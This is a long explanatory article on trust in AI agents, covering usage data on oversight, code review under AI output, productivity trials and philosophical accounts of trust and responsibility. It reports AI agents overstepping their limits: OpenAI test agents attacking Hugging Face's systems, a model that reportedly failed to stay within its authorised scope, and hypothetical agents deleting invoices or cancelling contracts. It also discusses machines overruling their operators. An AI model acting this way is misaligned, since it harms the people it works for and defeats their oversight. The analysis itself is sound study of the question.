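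The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data less favourably. It said experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. If experienced users also give the agent longer jobs, each turn offers more occasions to interrupt, and the rate per minute may not have risen at all.

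The data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Judging calibration would also require knowing how often the agent went wrong when nobody interrupted it. Anthropic also didn't follow a random group of users. Those who reached 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, and some may have trusted it more from the start.

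The rise in automatic approval may matter less than it seems, because people can approve actions manually without checking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the actions. A user who turns off prompts she no longer reads loses very little oversight. She might be safer with a few prompts, for actions she can't undo, than with hundreds.

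Supervision also fell as the work got harder. Among the agents that customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions would help a user who isn't watching if they came at the right points, but Anthropic concedes that they may not.

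Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them or, in effect, that users undertrust its product. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9 per cent of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a human would need for the job. A more serious weakness is that the five hours is a 50 per cent horizon, meaning that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Someone who won't leave an agent alone with such a task is not undertrusting it. Anthropic's internal data offers better support, because the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but it comes from employees using and assessing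 their own company's product.

### When output outgrows review

Many companies have a colleague review a coding agent's finished work instead of supervising the agent as it works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others can review before they become part of it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The data, including the labels for AI-written work, came from the company, which took no part in the analysis.

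By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the goal, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
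| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers who did look were increasingly likely to approve without commenting. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before.

Reviewers may have run out of time rather than fallen into automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, supports this explanation. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI code and code written without AI, until the two rates were about the same. People also reviewed AI code less often, by a median of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor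 counted equally, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it. Reviewers who had come to trust AI in particular would probably have treated the two kinds of code differently.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Many of the old reviews may have caught little, in which case skipping them was sensible. Alternatively, faults may be building up in code that nobody has reviewed. Counting reversals captures only the errors that someone finds, and He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

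Handing review to another machine doesn't necessarily reduce the work for humans. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which drew on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads, found that the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also reports that the company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

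### Do users know how much an agent helps them?

Operators who delegate work usually believe it saves them time, but they can be wrong. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to shorten them by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had shortened them by 20 per cent.

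Even after weeks of using the AI, these developers had too much trust in its ability to save them time. They never saw how long the same task took both with and without it, so ordinary experience gave them little evidence to correct the mistake.

The slowdown itself may well be out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

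| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR regards the results as very weak evidence of the size of the gain. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most.

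*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found that AI sped developers up by 6 per cent overall, but by 12 per cent on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. This suggests that developers can to some extent rank tasks by how much AI will help, while being far off about the size of the benefit.

The second trial therefore revises what METR found about the AI of early 2025 but doesn't show that people now judge their own gains accurately. People still report large gains. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was studying the company at the time, considered these answers very weak evidence. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as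 fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, though this estimate of company-wide progress isn't directly comparable to employees' estimates of their own speed.

### Competence and staying in scope

An operator who gives an agent access to accounts and files has to trust both that it can do the job and that it will do only what she has authorised. An agent may meet one of these expectations and not the other. It may handle every invoice correctly but also cancel a supplier's contract that nobody asked it to touch, or it may make frequent mistakes but never go beyond the invoices. What Lee and See call purpose, meaning what the designers built a machine to do, is a weaker basis for trusting an agent than for trusting a pump controller, because an agent can take actions that neither its designers nor its operator had in mind.

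A record of completed tasks is evidence of an agent's competence, but it can hide actions the agent wasn't authorized to take. If a clerk asks the agent to clear a backlog of disputed invoices and it deletes them, this will appear in the record as a success. A more capable agent may also do more damage when it exceeds its authority, because it is more likely to succeed at whatever it tries.

A clean record is also weak evidence when the fault is rare. If the clerk examines 300 tasks and finds that the agent never overstepped, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that does 100 tasks a day could then overstep about once a day.

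These worries became real in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew significantly faster after it responded to the incident.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report that month, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported objection was to this behaviour, not to the quality of the model's work. OpenAI had already released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which can reportedly finish a week's work.

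The two kinds of trust also call for different precautions. If the clerk doubts the agent's competence, she can check more of its work or give it shorter tasks. If she doubts that it will stay in scope, checking the invoices won't help, because it may overstep somewhere else. She can instead give it an account that can read the delivery records but not change them, and can pay only suppliers already on the company's list, though it could still pay the wrong supplier on that list.

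## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

The clerk who lets her agent pay only the suppliers on a list limits the harm it can do. Many philosophers would say that she relies on the agent but doesn't trust it, and that nobody can trust a machine. They use "trust" in a stricter sense than Lee and See, who apply the word to both people and machines. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of the word, but it also bears on how much an operator should check and who should be held responsible for the harm when a machine fails.

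### Betrayal and disappointment

The modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. She observed that we can keep relying on people after we stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, we may still have to buy food there, and we may count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, but we have lost confidence in the goodwill of the people around us. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which leaves them able to harm us even though we don't expect them to.

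She distinguishes trust from reliance by how we can fairly react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who had promised to wake them and didn't bother would have let them down.

Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

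1. Someone we trust can betray us, while someone or something we merely rely on can only disappoint us.
2. Only a party with goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have neither.
4. We can therefore rely on machines but not trust them.

Later philosophers mostly kept the link between trust and betrayal but disagreed about what betrayal requires. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill from her. Others proposed different conditions:

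| Philosopher | What it is to trust someone | Why a machine seems not to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Baier (1986) | To depend on their goodwill | It has no goodwill |
| Richard Holton (1994) | To rely on them from the "participant stance", ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they don't | Resentment and gratitude are out of place |
| Karen Jones (1996) | To be optimistic about their goodwill and competence, and to expect that the thought of our counting on them will move them | Nothing moves it in this way |
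| Katherine Hawley (2014) | To believe that they have a commitment, and to rely on them to meet it | It makes no commitments |

Hawley distinguishes not trusting something from distrusting it. If a neighbour has never offered to lend you her car, you don't trust her to lend it, but you don't distrust her either, because she has no commitment to break. A machine without commitments would likewise be neither trusted nor distrusted. The claim that nobody can trust a machine therefore doesn't imply that people should avoid using one.

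The argument doesn't require the trusted party to be human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Jones's claim that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". By artificial agents she meant bodies such as firms and governments, and Baier's account also covers firms and nations. Whether an AI system could be trusted then depends on what the system is like, so the third step could be true of a pump controller but false of some future machine.

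### Ryan on "trustworthy AI"

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines that treated AI itself, not only the organisations behind it, as something people could trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) used philosophers' accounts of trust to argue that this was a mistake.

Ryan divides accounts of trust into three kinds. All of them require the person who trusts to have confidence in the other party, to think it competent and to be vulnerable to what it does, and AI can meet these conditions. Affective accounts, such as Baier's and Jones's, also require the trusted party to have goodwill. Normative accounts add that the trusted party ought to do what it is trusted to do and can appropriately be blamed if it doesn't. Ryan argues that AI meets neither of these further requirements because it feels nothing and cannot bear moral responsibility. Rational accounts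 set no requirements about motives and treat trust as a prediction, usually from past behaviour. AI satisfies these accounts, but Ryan holds that they describe reliance rather than trust.

Ryan's example, from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The example shows that one kind of trust goes beyond prediction. It doesn't show that this is the only kind, as Ryan needs it to in order to rule out the rational account altogether.

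Ryan also notes, following O'Neill, that people sometimes give trust that the record doesn't support, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. There can be good reason to do this with a person, who may live up to the trust because someone has shown it. Trust in machines differs in this respect. An inspection program won't find more faults just because the inspector trusts it, so trusting it beyond the evidence is overtrust.

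*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also concludes that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and raises the concern that patients may have to depend on them for medical decisions. Donati (2025) rejects both the view that trust in autonomous agents is always misplaced and the view that it is "genuine" trust. She argues that dealing with these agents is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object.

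Ryan's case is weaker against accounts of trustworthiness that don't mention feelings. In 2012 Jones described a trustworthy person as someone who treats the fact that others are counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. A language model may give a different answer when a user writes that her job depends on it. Whether the model takes this as a reason or the words merely change its output depends on what it is to act for a reason, and Ryan's point that AI feels nothing doesn't settle that. He also confined his argument to systems built for limited tasks, which today's most general models no longer resemble.

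### Trusting a rope

A more radical reply denies that trust has to be directed at an agent. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) describes one form of trust as relying on something without asking whether it will work. Suppose two climbers hang from identical ropes. The novice keeps worrying about hers, while the experienced climber thinks only about the next hold. Both rely on their ropes equally, but only the experienced climber trusts hers in Nguyen's sense.

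With this attitude, the climber is disposed both to accept that the rope will hold and to set aside questions about it. Strong evidence, such as a visible cut, can still overcome both dispositions. Nguyen's main argument for the attitude is that people have limited minds. Someone who questioned her memory, her eyes and the ground at every step would have no attention left for anything else.

Nguyen noticed the difference between reliance and trust after another driver hit his car head-on. He depended on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer take them for granted. An account of trust based on goodwill doesn't easily explain what he lost, because he thought no worse of other drivers' intentions.

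Nguyen accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. People say that the ground betrayed them after an earthquake, or that their memory is betraying them as they lose it. In his view, when we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure resembles the failure of our own hand. A steering wheel that suddenly stops responding is far more disturbing than a collapsing bookshelf, which is only annoying.

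Nguyen's account explains the feeling of betrayal very well, but Baier's betrayed friend also has a complaint against someone who could apologise or make amends. Nguyen agrees that nobody can morally criticise a rope, and he offers his account as one form of trust alongside the kind directed at agents. He has therefore found a second meaning of "trust", and perhaps of "betrayal", but Baier's argument still holds for the kind of trust she was describing.

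Nguyen's account fits the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who plotted their GPS position every hour without asking whether it was right. He calls people technologically gullible if they build new tools into their lives too readily, and he warns that a search engine may change how it works without its users' knowledge. Such trust is risky because people can place it in things that don't deserve it, so calibration matters at least as much for this form of trust as for Lee and See's.

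### Trusting the people behind the machine

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine actually trust the people who made it or run it. Sanford Goldberg has argued along these lines that we hold designers to account when their products fail. If he is right, someone who feels betrayed by her phone is really blaming the manufacturer.

Philip Nickel (2022) developed a version for medicine. A clinician who uses an AI application gives it discretion over a medical question, such as which scans need a second look. To avoid calling the application itself the trusted party, Nickel suggests that its developers and suppliers exercise this discretion through it. By inviting clinicians to depend on their product, they take on commitments to those clinicians.

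Discretion was already central to Baier's account. When we trust someone, we let them look after something we care about and usually let them decide how, so they can also fail by taking on too much. Baier's example is a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better. However kind her motives, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents only put her in charge of the child. An AI agent that cancels a contract nobody asked it to touch oversteps in the same way. If Nickel is right, the complaint should go to the people who supplied the agent.

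Ryan accepts that we can trust companies and the people who work for them. He says users of the auction site eBay trust the company to protect them from fraud but merely rely on its algorithms. This is his reply to Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, who argue that we can trust a network that includes both people and artificial agents. Balis and O'Neill (2022) draw the boundary less sharply in *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command from the British defence think tank RUSI. They think that in more mature uses of AI, the trusted party will probably include both the system and its provider.

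Nguyen raises two problems for this approach. First, the makers of a system that learns from data may neither understand nor fully control it, so their good intentions give us little reason to trust it. Second, even with a simple product, we often want to know whether a particular object can be trusted. The safety of an old rope, for example, depends on how its owner has used it, whatever the maker intended.

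These objections show that trust in the makers isn't enough, though it may still be necessary. A radiologist has to know whether the company that sold her a program reported its tests honestly, because she can't repeat them all. But even an honest company can sell a program that fails on her scanner. Trust in the company should make her more confident in its test results, but the program still has to be tested on her scanner.

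### Expectations and functions

Balis and O'Neill also define trust in AI as holding certain positive expectations of its behaviour, without assuming anything about its intentions or morals. They know that purists object to the word, but they adopt it because computer scientists and governments already use it this way.

"Expect" has two meanings, though. When a sailor expects the tide to turn at six, she is making a prediction. When she expects her crew to be on board by then, she is also making a demand, and she can reproach them if they are late. Balis and O'Neill's definition requires only the prediction, so by their standard she could be said to trust the tide. That definition is adequate if a commander only needs to know what a system will do, but it doesn't answer Baier's argument, which concerns expectations that give grounds for reproach.

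Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) try to find such a standard for machines without attributing motives to them. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is defective, even though hearts have no motives. Artefacts also have functions, which may come from their designers' plans or from whatever has led people to keep producing them. Simion and Kelp argue that these functions give an AI system obligations of a kind, and that the system is trustworthy if it meets them. For example, a program built to find tumours falls short of this standard when it misses one.

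The account works best when a machine's function is clear and matches what its user needs. A recommendation program built to keep people watching may keep a user watching when she wanted to learn something and go to bed. It has fulfilled its function, but she would be unwise to trust it to choose what she watches. Simion and Kelp could reply that its proper function includes serving its users, but its makers may not have intended that. A general-purpose language model poses a different problem, because it may have no function specific enough to determine how well it should draft a will.

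A defective heart doesn't betray anyone, so Ryan could accept everything that Simion and Kelp say about functions and call it a good theory of reliability. Their account still gives operators a reason to ask what a system was built to do as well as how often it succeeds. Lee and See gave similar advice when they listed purpose among the bases of trust.

### Can machines do the trusting?

Mariarosaria Taddeo (2010) examined trust between artificial agents, where neither side has goodwill. Suppose a program has to choose another program to fetch some data. In her model, the first program compares the candidate's success rate on similar tasks with a threshold. If the candidate passes, the first program delegates the task and doesn't supervise it. Trust saves it the effort of doing the task itself or monitoring the other program.

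Taddeo's model shows how much of trust's practical role does not depend on feelings. Unlike Baier's account, it also gives a definite rule for when to delegate. But a program that follows the rule can be wrong only about the other program's success rate, so "trust" here means a decision about reliance, as Ryan would argue.

*Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) extends the idea to relations between AI and people. Maggetti argues that AI systems do things that work like trust, such as giving some human inputs more weight than others and adjusting that weight to how reliable a source has been. In the same sense, a system that ignores conflicting or unreliable data would be distrusting the people who supplied it. He doesn't claim that AI systems have feelings or consciousness.

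This standard for trust is so low that an email filter would count as trusting the senders it learns to let through. Still, Maggetti identifies a real design problem. When an operator overrides a system's recommendation, the system could treat her action as a correction or a mistake, and its designers have to decide how much weight to give her judgement.

Maggetti explores a machine's "distrust" of its operators through imagined scenarios based on two events: the false alarm at a Soviet missile-warning centre in 1983 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In the real 1983 incident, the officer on duty rightly judged that a reported missile attack was false, so a machine with the power to overrule him could have been catastrophic. At Chernobyl, the operators had disabled safety systems before a test, and a machine that refused to let them might have prevented the explosion. Maggetti concedes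 that the same autonomy that lets a system stop a human error can create new dangers. A designer who calls the machine's behaviour "distrust" still doesn't know which kind of case it will face.

### Does checking show a lack of trust?

Calibration requires an operator to revise her trust as evidence comes in. On some philosophical accounts, however, she trusts less the more she checks, and constant recalibration would look like the absence of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who monitors and constrains other people, and gives them no chance to prove themselves, may rely on them but does not trust them. In Nguyen's sense, too, an operator who questioned every output would trust none of them.

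Nguyen's account allows a reply, because he distinguishes general questions about a source from questions about what it delivers on a given occasion. A psychologist who studies the failings of memory still trusts her own if she simply acts on what she remembers about today's appointments. A single doubt does not end trust either. A man may trust a friend on film trivia, suspect that she is wrong about one cast list, and still accept what she says about other films. People can also investigate a source first and stop questioning it afterwards.

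An operator's trust can therefore be unquestioning within limits set by earlier checks. The technician who relies on her insect-identification program only for clear photographs could test it on such photographs and then accept its answers about them without question. Lee and See would call this specificity.

The weakness of this reply is that conditions change, and someone who has stopped asking questions is less likely to notice. It helps to have someone else ask them, or to schedule a time for asking. Suppose the technician accepts every answer on a clear photograph, while a colleague checks 20 of them each Friday and reconsiders whether to rely on the program if two or more are wrong. As long as the program errs 1 per cent of the time, the colleague will raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks. If an update pushes the error rate to 10 per cent, he has a 61 per cent chance of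 noticing in the first week and an 85 per cent chance of noticing within two. The technician still does not have to think about the question during the week.

Maggetti draws a similar idea, "watchful trust", from work on public institutions. It combines trust with vigilant oversight. He also mentions Johann Laux's (2024) proposal to build distrust into the institutions that oversee AI, as constitutions do with checks and balances. Individual users can then be trusting because the overseers are responsible for being suspicious. That works only if the overseers have evidence independent of the program's.

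We also have a moral reason not to check up on people that doesn't apply to machines. Baier thought that trust between people needs tact and a willingness to forgive, and that an unforgiving attitude on one side and touchiness on the other can quickly destroy it. A colleague who finds someone going through her work every evening may reasonably take offence. The technician has no such relationship with her program, so in deciding whether to check it, she has to consider only the time and attention a check takes and whether it is likely to catch anything.

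### When may someone rely on a system that nobody can follow?

Suppose a program reads scans better than most radiologists, but nobody, including its developers, can follow how it reaches a particular result. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) addressed this problem for computer simulations, which may involve far more steps than a person could check. They argued that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following those steps.

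Computational reliabilism builds on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a table in front of them because eyesight is usually right about such things. Under computational reliabilism, someone is likewise justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process.

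One objection is that a process can be reliable without anybody knowing it. If a doctor picked an untested program that happened to be excellent, few people would call her choice justified. Durán and Formanek's theory is useful here because it also sets out where evidence of reliability can come from. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match the world, and whether different models and assumptions give similar results. They can also look at the successes and failures of earlier simulations and draw on experts' knowledge of the subject.

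In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI. They added that a doctor who is justified in believing a program's result is not necessarily justified in acting on it. For instance, a program may correctly identify an operation as the best chance of survival, but the patient may prefer a quiet last year at home.

The main difficulty is to say how reliable the process is. Any case belongs to many classes, and a program may have a different success rate in each. Statisticians know this as the reference-class problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed a closely related objection against reliabilism in 1998, when they argued that the theory gives no verdict until someone says which type of process a belief came from. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has had a scan on an older machine:

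| Class to which her scan belongs | Scans tested | Share the program got right |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 5,000 | 94% |
| Scans of women | 2,400 | 96% |
| Scans of patients over 65 | 1,500 | 90% |
| Scans from this model of machine | 200 | 82% |
| Women over 65 on this model of machine | 14 | 79% |

All five figures are true of this scan. To say that the program is "reliable" in her case, one has to choose among them.

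Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The last row is the narrowest, but 11 right answers out of 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49 to 95 per cent. Without that row, we can't use his advice to choose among the classes for women, older patients and the old machine, because they overlap and none contains another.

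James Beebe (2004) proposed a better stopping point for reliabilists, which is to keep dividing a class until no further factor affects the success rate. If the model of machine matters and the patient's sex doesn't, the radiologist should use a class defined by the model. In principle this gives a single answer, but she has to know which factors matter, and the tests can reveal only factors that somebody recorded.

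Opacity becomes a problem again here. An engineer who knows that grainy images from older machines easily mislead the program has a reason to choose that row before she has seen many results. Without that knowledge, she has to wait for failures to accumulate. Durán and Formanek can reply that they asked people to do without a complete grasp of every step, not without expert knowledge. That is fair, but it makes their position less of an alternative to understanding than it first appears.

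The right class may also depend on the purpose. Mark Heller argued in 1995 that the context of a discussion determines how broadly to describe a process. A hospital choosing one program for all its patients can use the 94 per cent figure, but a radiologist reading one patient's scan needs a narrower class.

She can leave the question open if her own accuracy lies outside the range of these figures, just as she could with a new system whose accuracy nobody knew exactly. If errors of every kind cost the same and she is right about 70 per cent of such scans by herself, she should follow the program whichever well-tested class is correct. If she is right about 88 per cent, the classes disagree, and she needs more evidence. (Her own accuracy raises the same problem, since she may also do worse with grainy images.)

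### Weapons that adapt

A success rate is an even poorer guide when the system itself changes, as Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) argued about autonomous weapons. They distinguish trust based on predictability, which needs only consistent behaviour, from what they call interpersonal trust, which rests on understanding a system's values, beliefs and dispositions. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion aid for teams that develop AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, summarises their paper.

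Predictability may be enough for a simple tool. If a gun follows fixed rules in a well-defined setting, its crew can learn what it does and plan around it. But a weapon that learns may respond to a new enemy tactic in a way nobody has seen before, and its record only shows how it dealt with old tactics. To foresee its response, a commander would need to know something more general, such as what it classifies as a threat and how much risk to bystanders it accepts to destroy one. Soldiers often know this sort of thing about each other, which lets them guess what a comrade will do in a situation neither has faced.

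"Interpersonal trust" is probably not the right name for this. A general may understand an enemy commander's values and habits well enough to predict his every move without trusting him at all. Knowledge of dispositions is a deeper basis for prediction, and it doesn't require goodwill. Roff and Danks's argument can therefore succeed even if Baier is right that nobody can trust a machine.

They think operators don't get this understanding from the way the armed forces buy and deploy systems and train people. They propose training in how the systems make decisions, more transparent designs, and continuing evaluation. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024, includes requirements for all three. In some experiments, explanations didn't help people spot errors, which is a reason for caution about the first two. Continuing evaluation is the hardest to do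 without, because an adaptive weapon that an operator understood last month may behave differently today.

### Who answers for harm when trust was reasonable?

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the dose that a well-tested program recommends. The dose is wrong because the patient is taking a rare combination of drugs that no test covered, and the patient dies. Nothing in the case could have warned the nurse. If her reliance on the program was reasonable, it would be unfair to blame her for the death, although she may well feel terrible.

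Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that blaming the makers of a machine that learns can be unfair. Such a machine may act in ways that its makers could neither foresee nor control, and we don't usually blame people for what they couldn't control. On his view, our ordinary ways of assigning responsibility then leave a gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible.

Ryan rejects this conclusion. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying that the car makes its own decisions. Companies have a duty to make sure their products don't cause harm. He answers the objection that this would slow progress by saying that we should want more caution. He also resists calling AI trustworthy for this reason, since people who say that the car broke their trust are treating the car as the responsible party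 instead of the company.

Ryan gives good reasons to make companies answer for their products, but those reasons don't show that a company is always at fault. A firm that tested its program as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask can still owe the patient's family compensation and have a duty to repair the defect. The law often requires a person injured by a product to prove that it was defective, but not that the maker was careless. If we separate the duty to compensate from blame, someone can be responsible for the harm even when nobody deserves blame for it. Matthias's gap would then apply only to blame, as it does in many accidents that involve no AI.

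More often, somebody could have done better. The hospital may have bought the program based on tests with younger patients, or a manager may have left the nurse no time to check unusual prescriptions. If trust is reasonable within bounds, the people who set the bounds should answer for setting them badly, and the operator should answer for going outside them. Maggetti reports that scholars have called for such shared accountability among the people who build, use and oversee AI. Each of them may blame the others, so an organisation needs to settle who is responsible for which bounds before anything goes wrong.

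Joanna Bryson, whose view Balis and O'Neill mention, argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because we can build it so that people remain accountable for its failures. That accountability would help the patient's family, but the nurse deciding whether to give the dose would still have to judge how likely the program was to be right.

Reasonable reliance does not always protect people from blame, either. Maggetti describes experiments by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) and related researchers in which, when a sentencing decision turned out to be a mistake, people placed extra blame on judges who had used AI advice, even though the judges had made the decisions themselves. Judges therefore have the same reason to ignore good advice as the worker whose evaluator thinks less of her for switching to an AI's answer.
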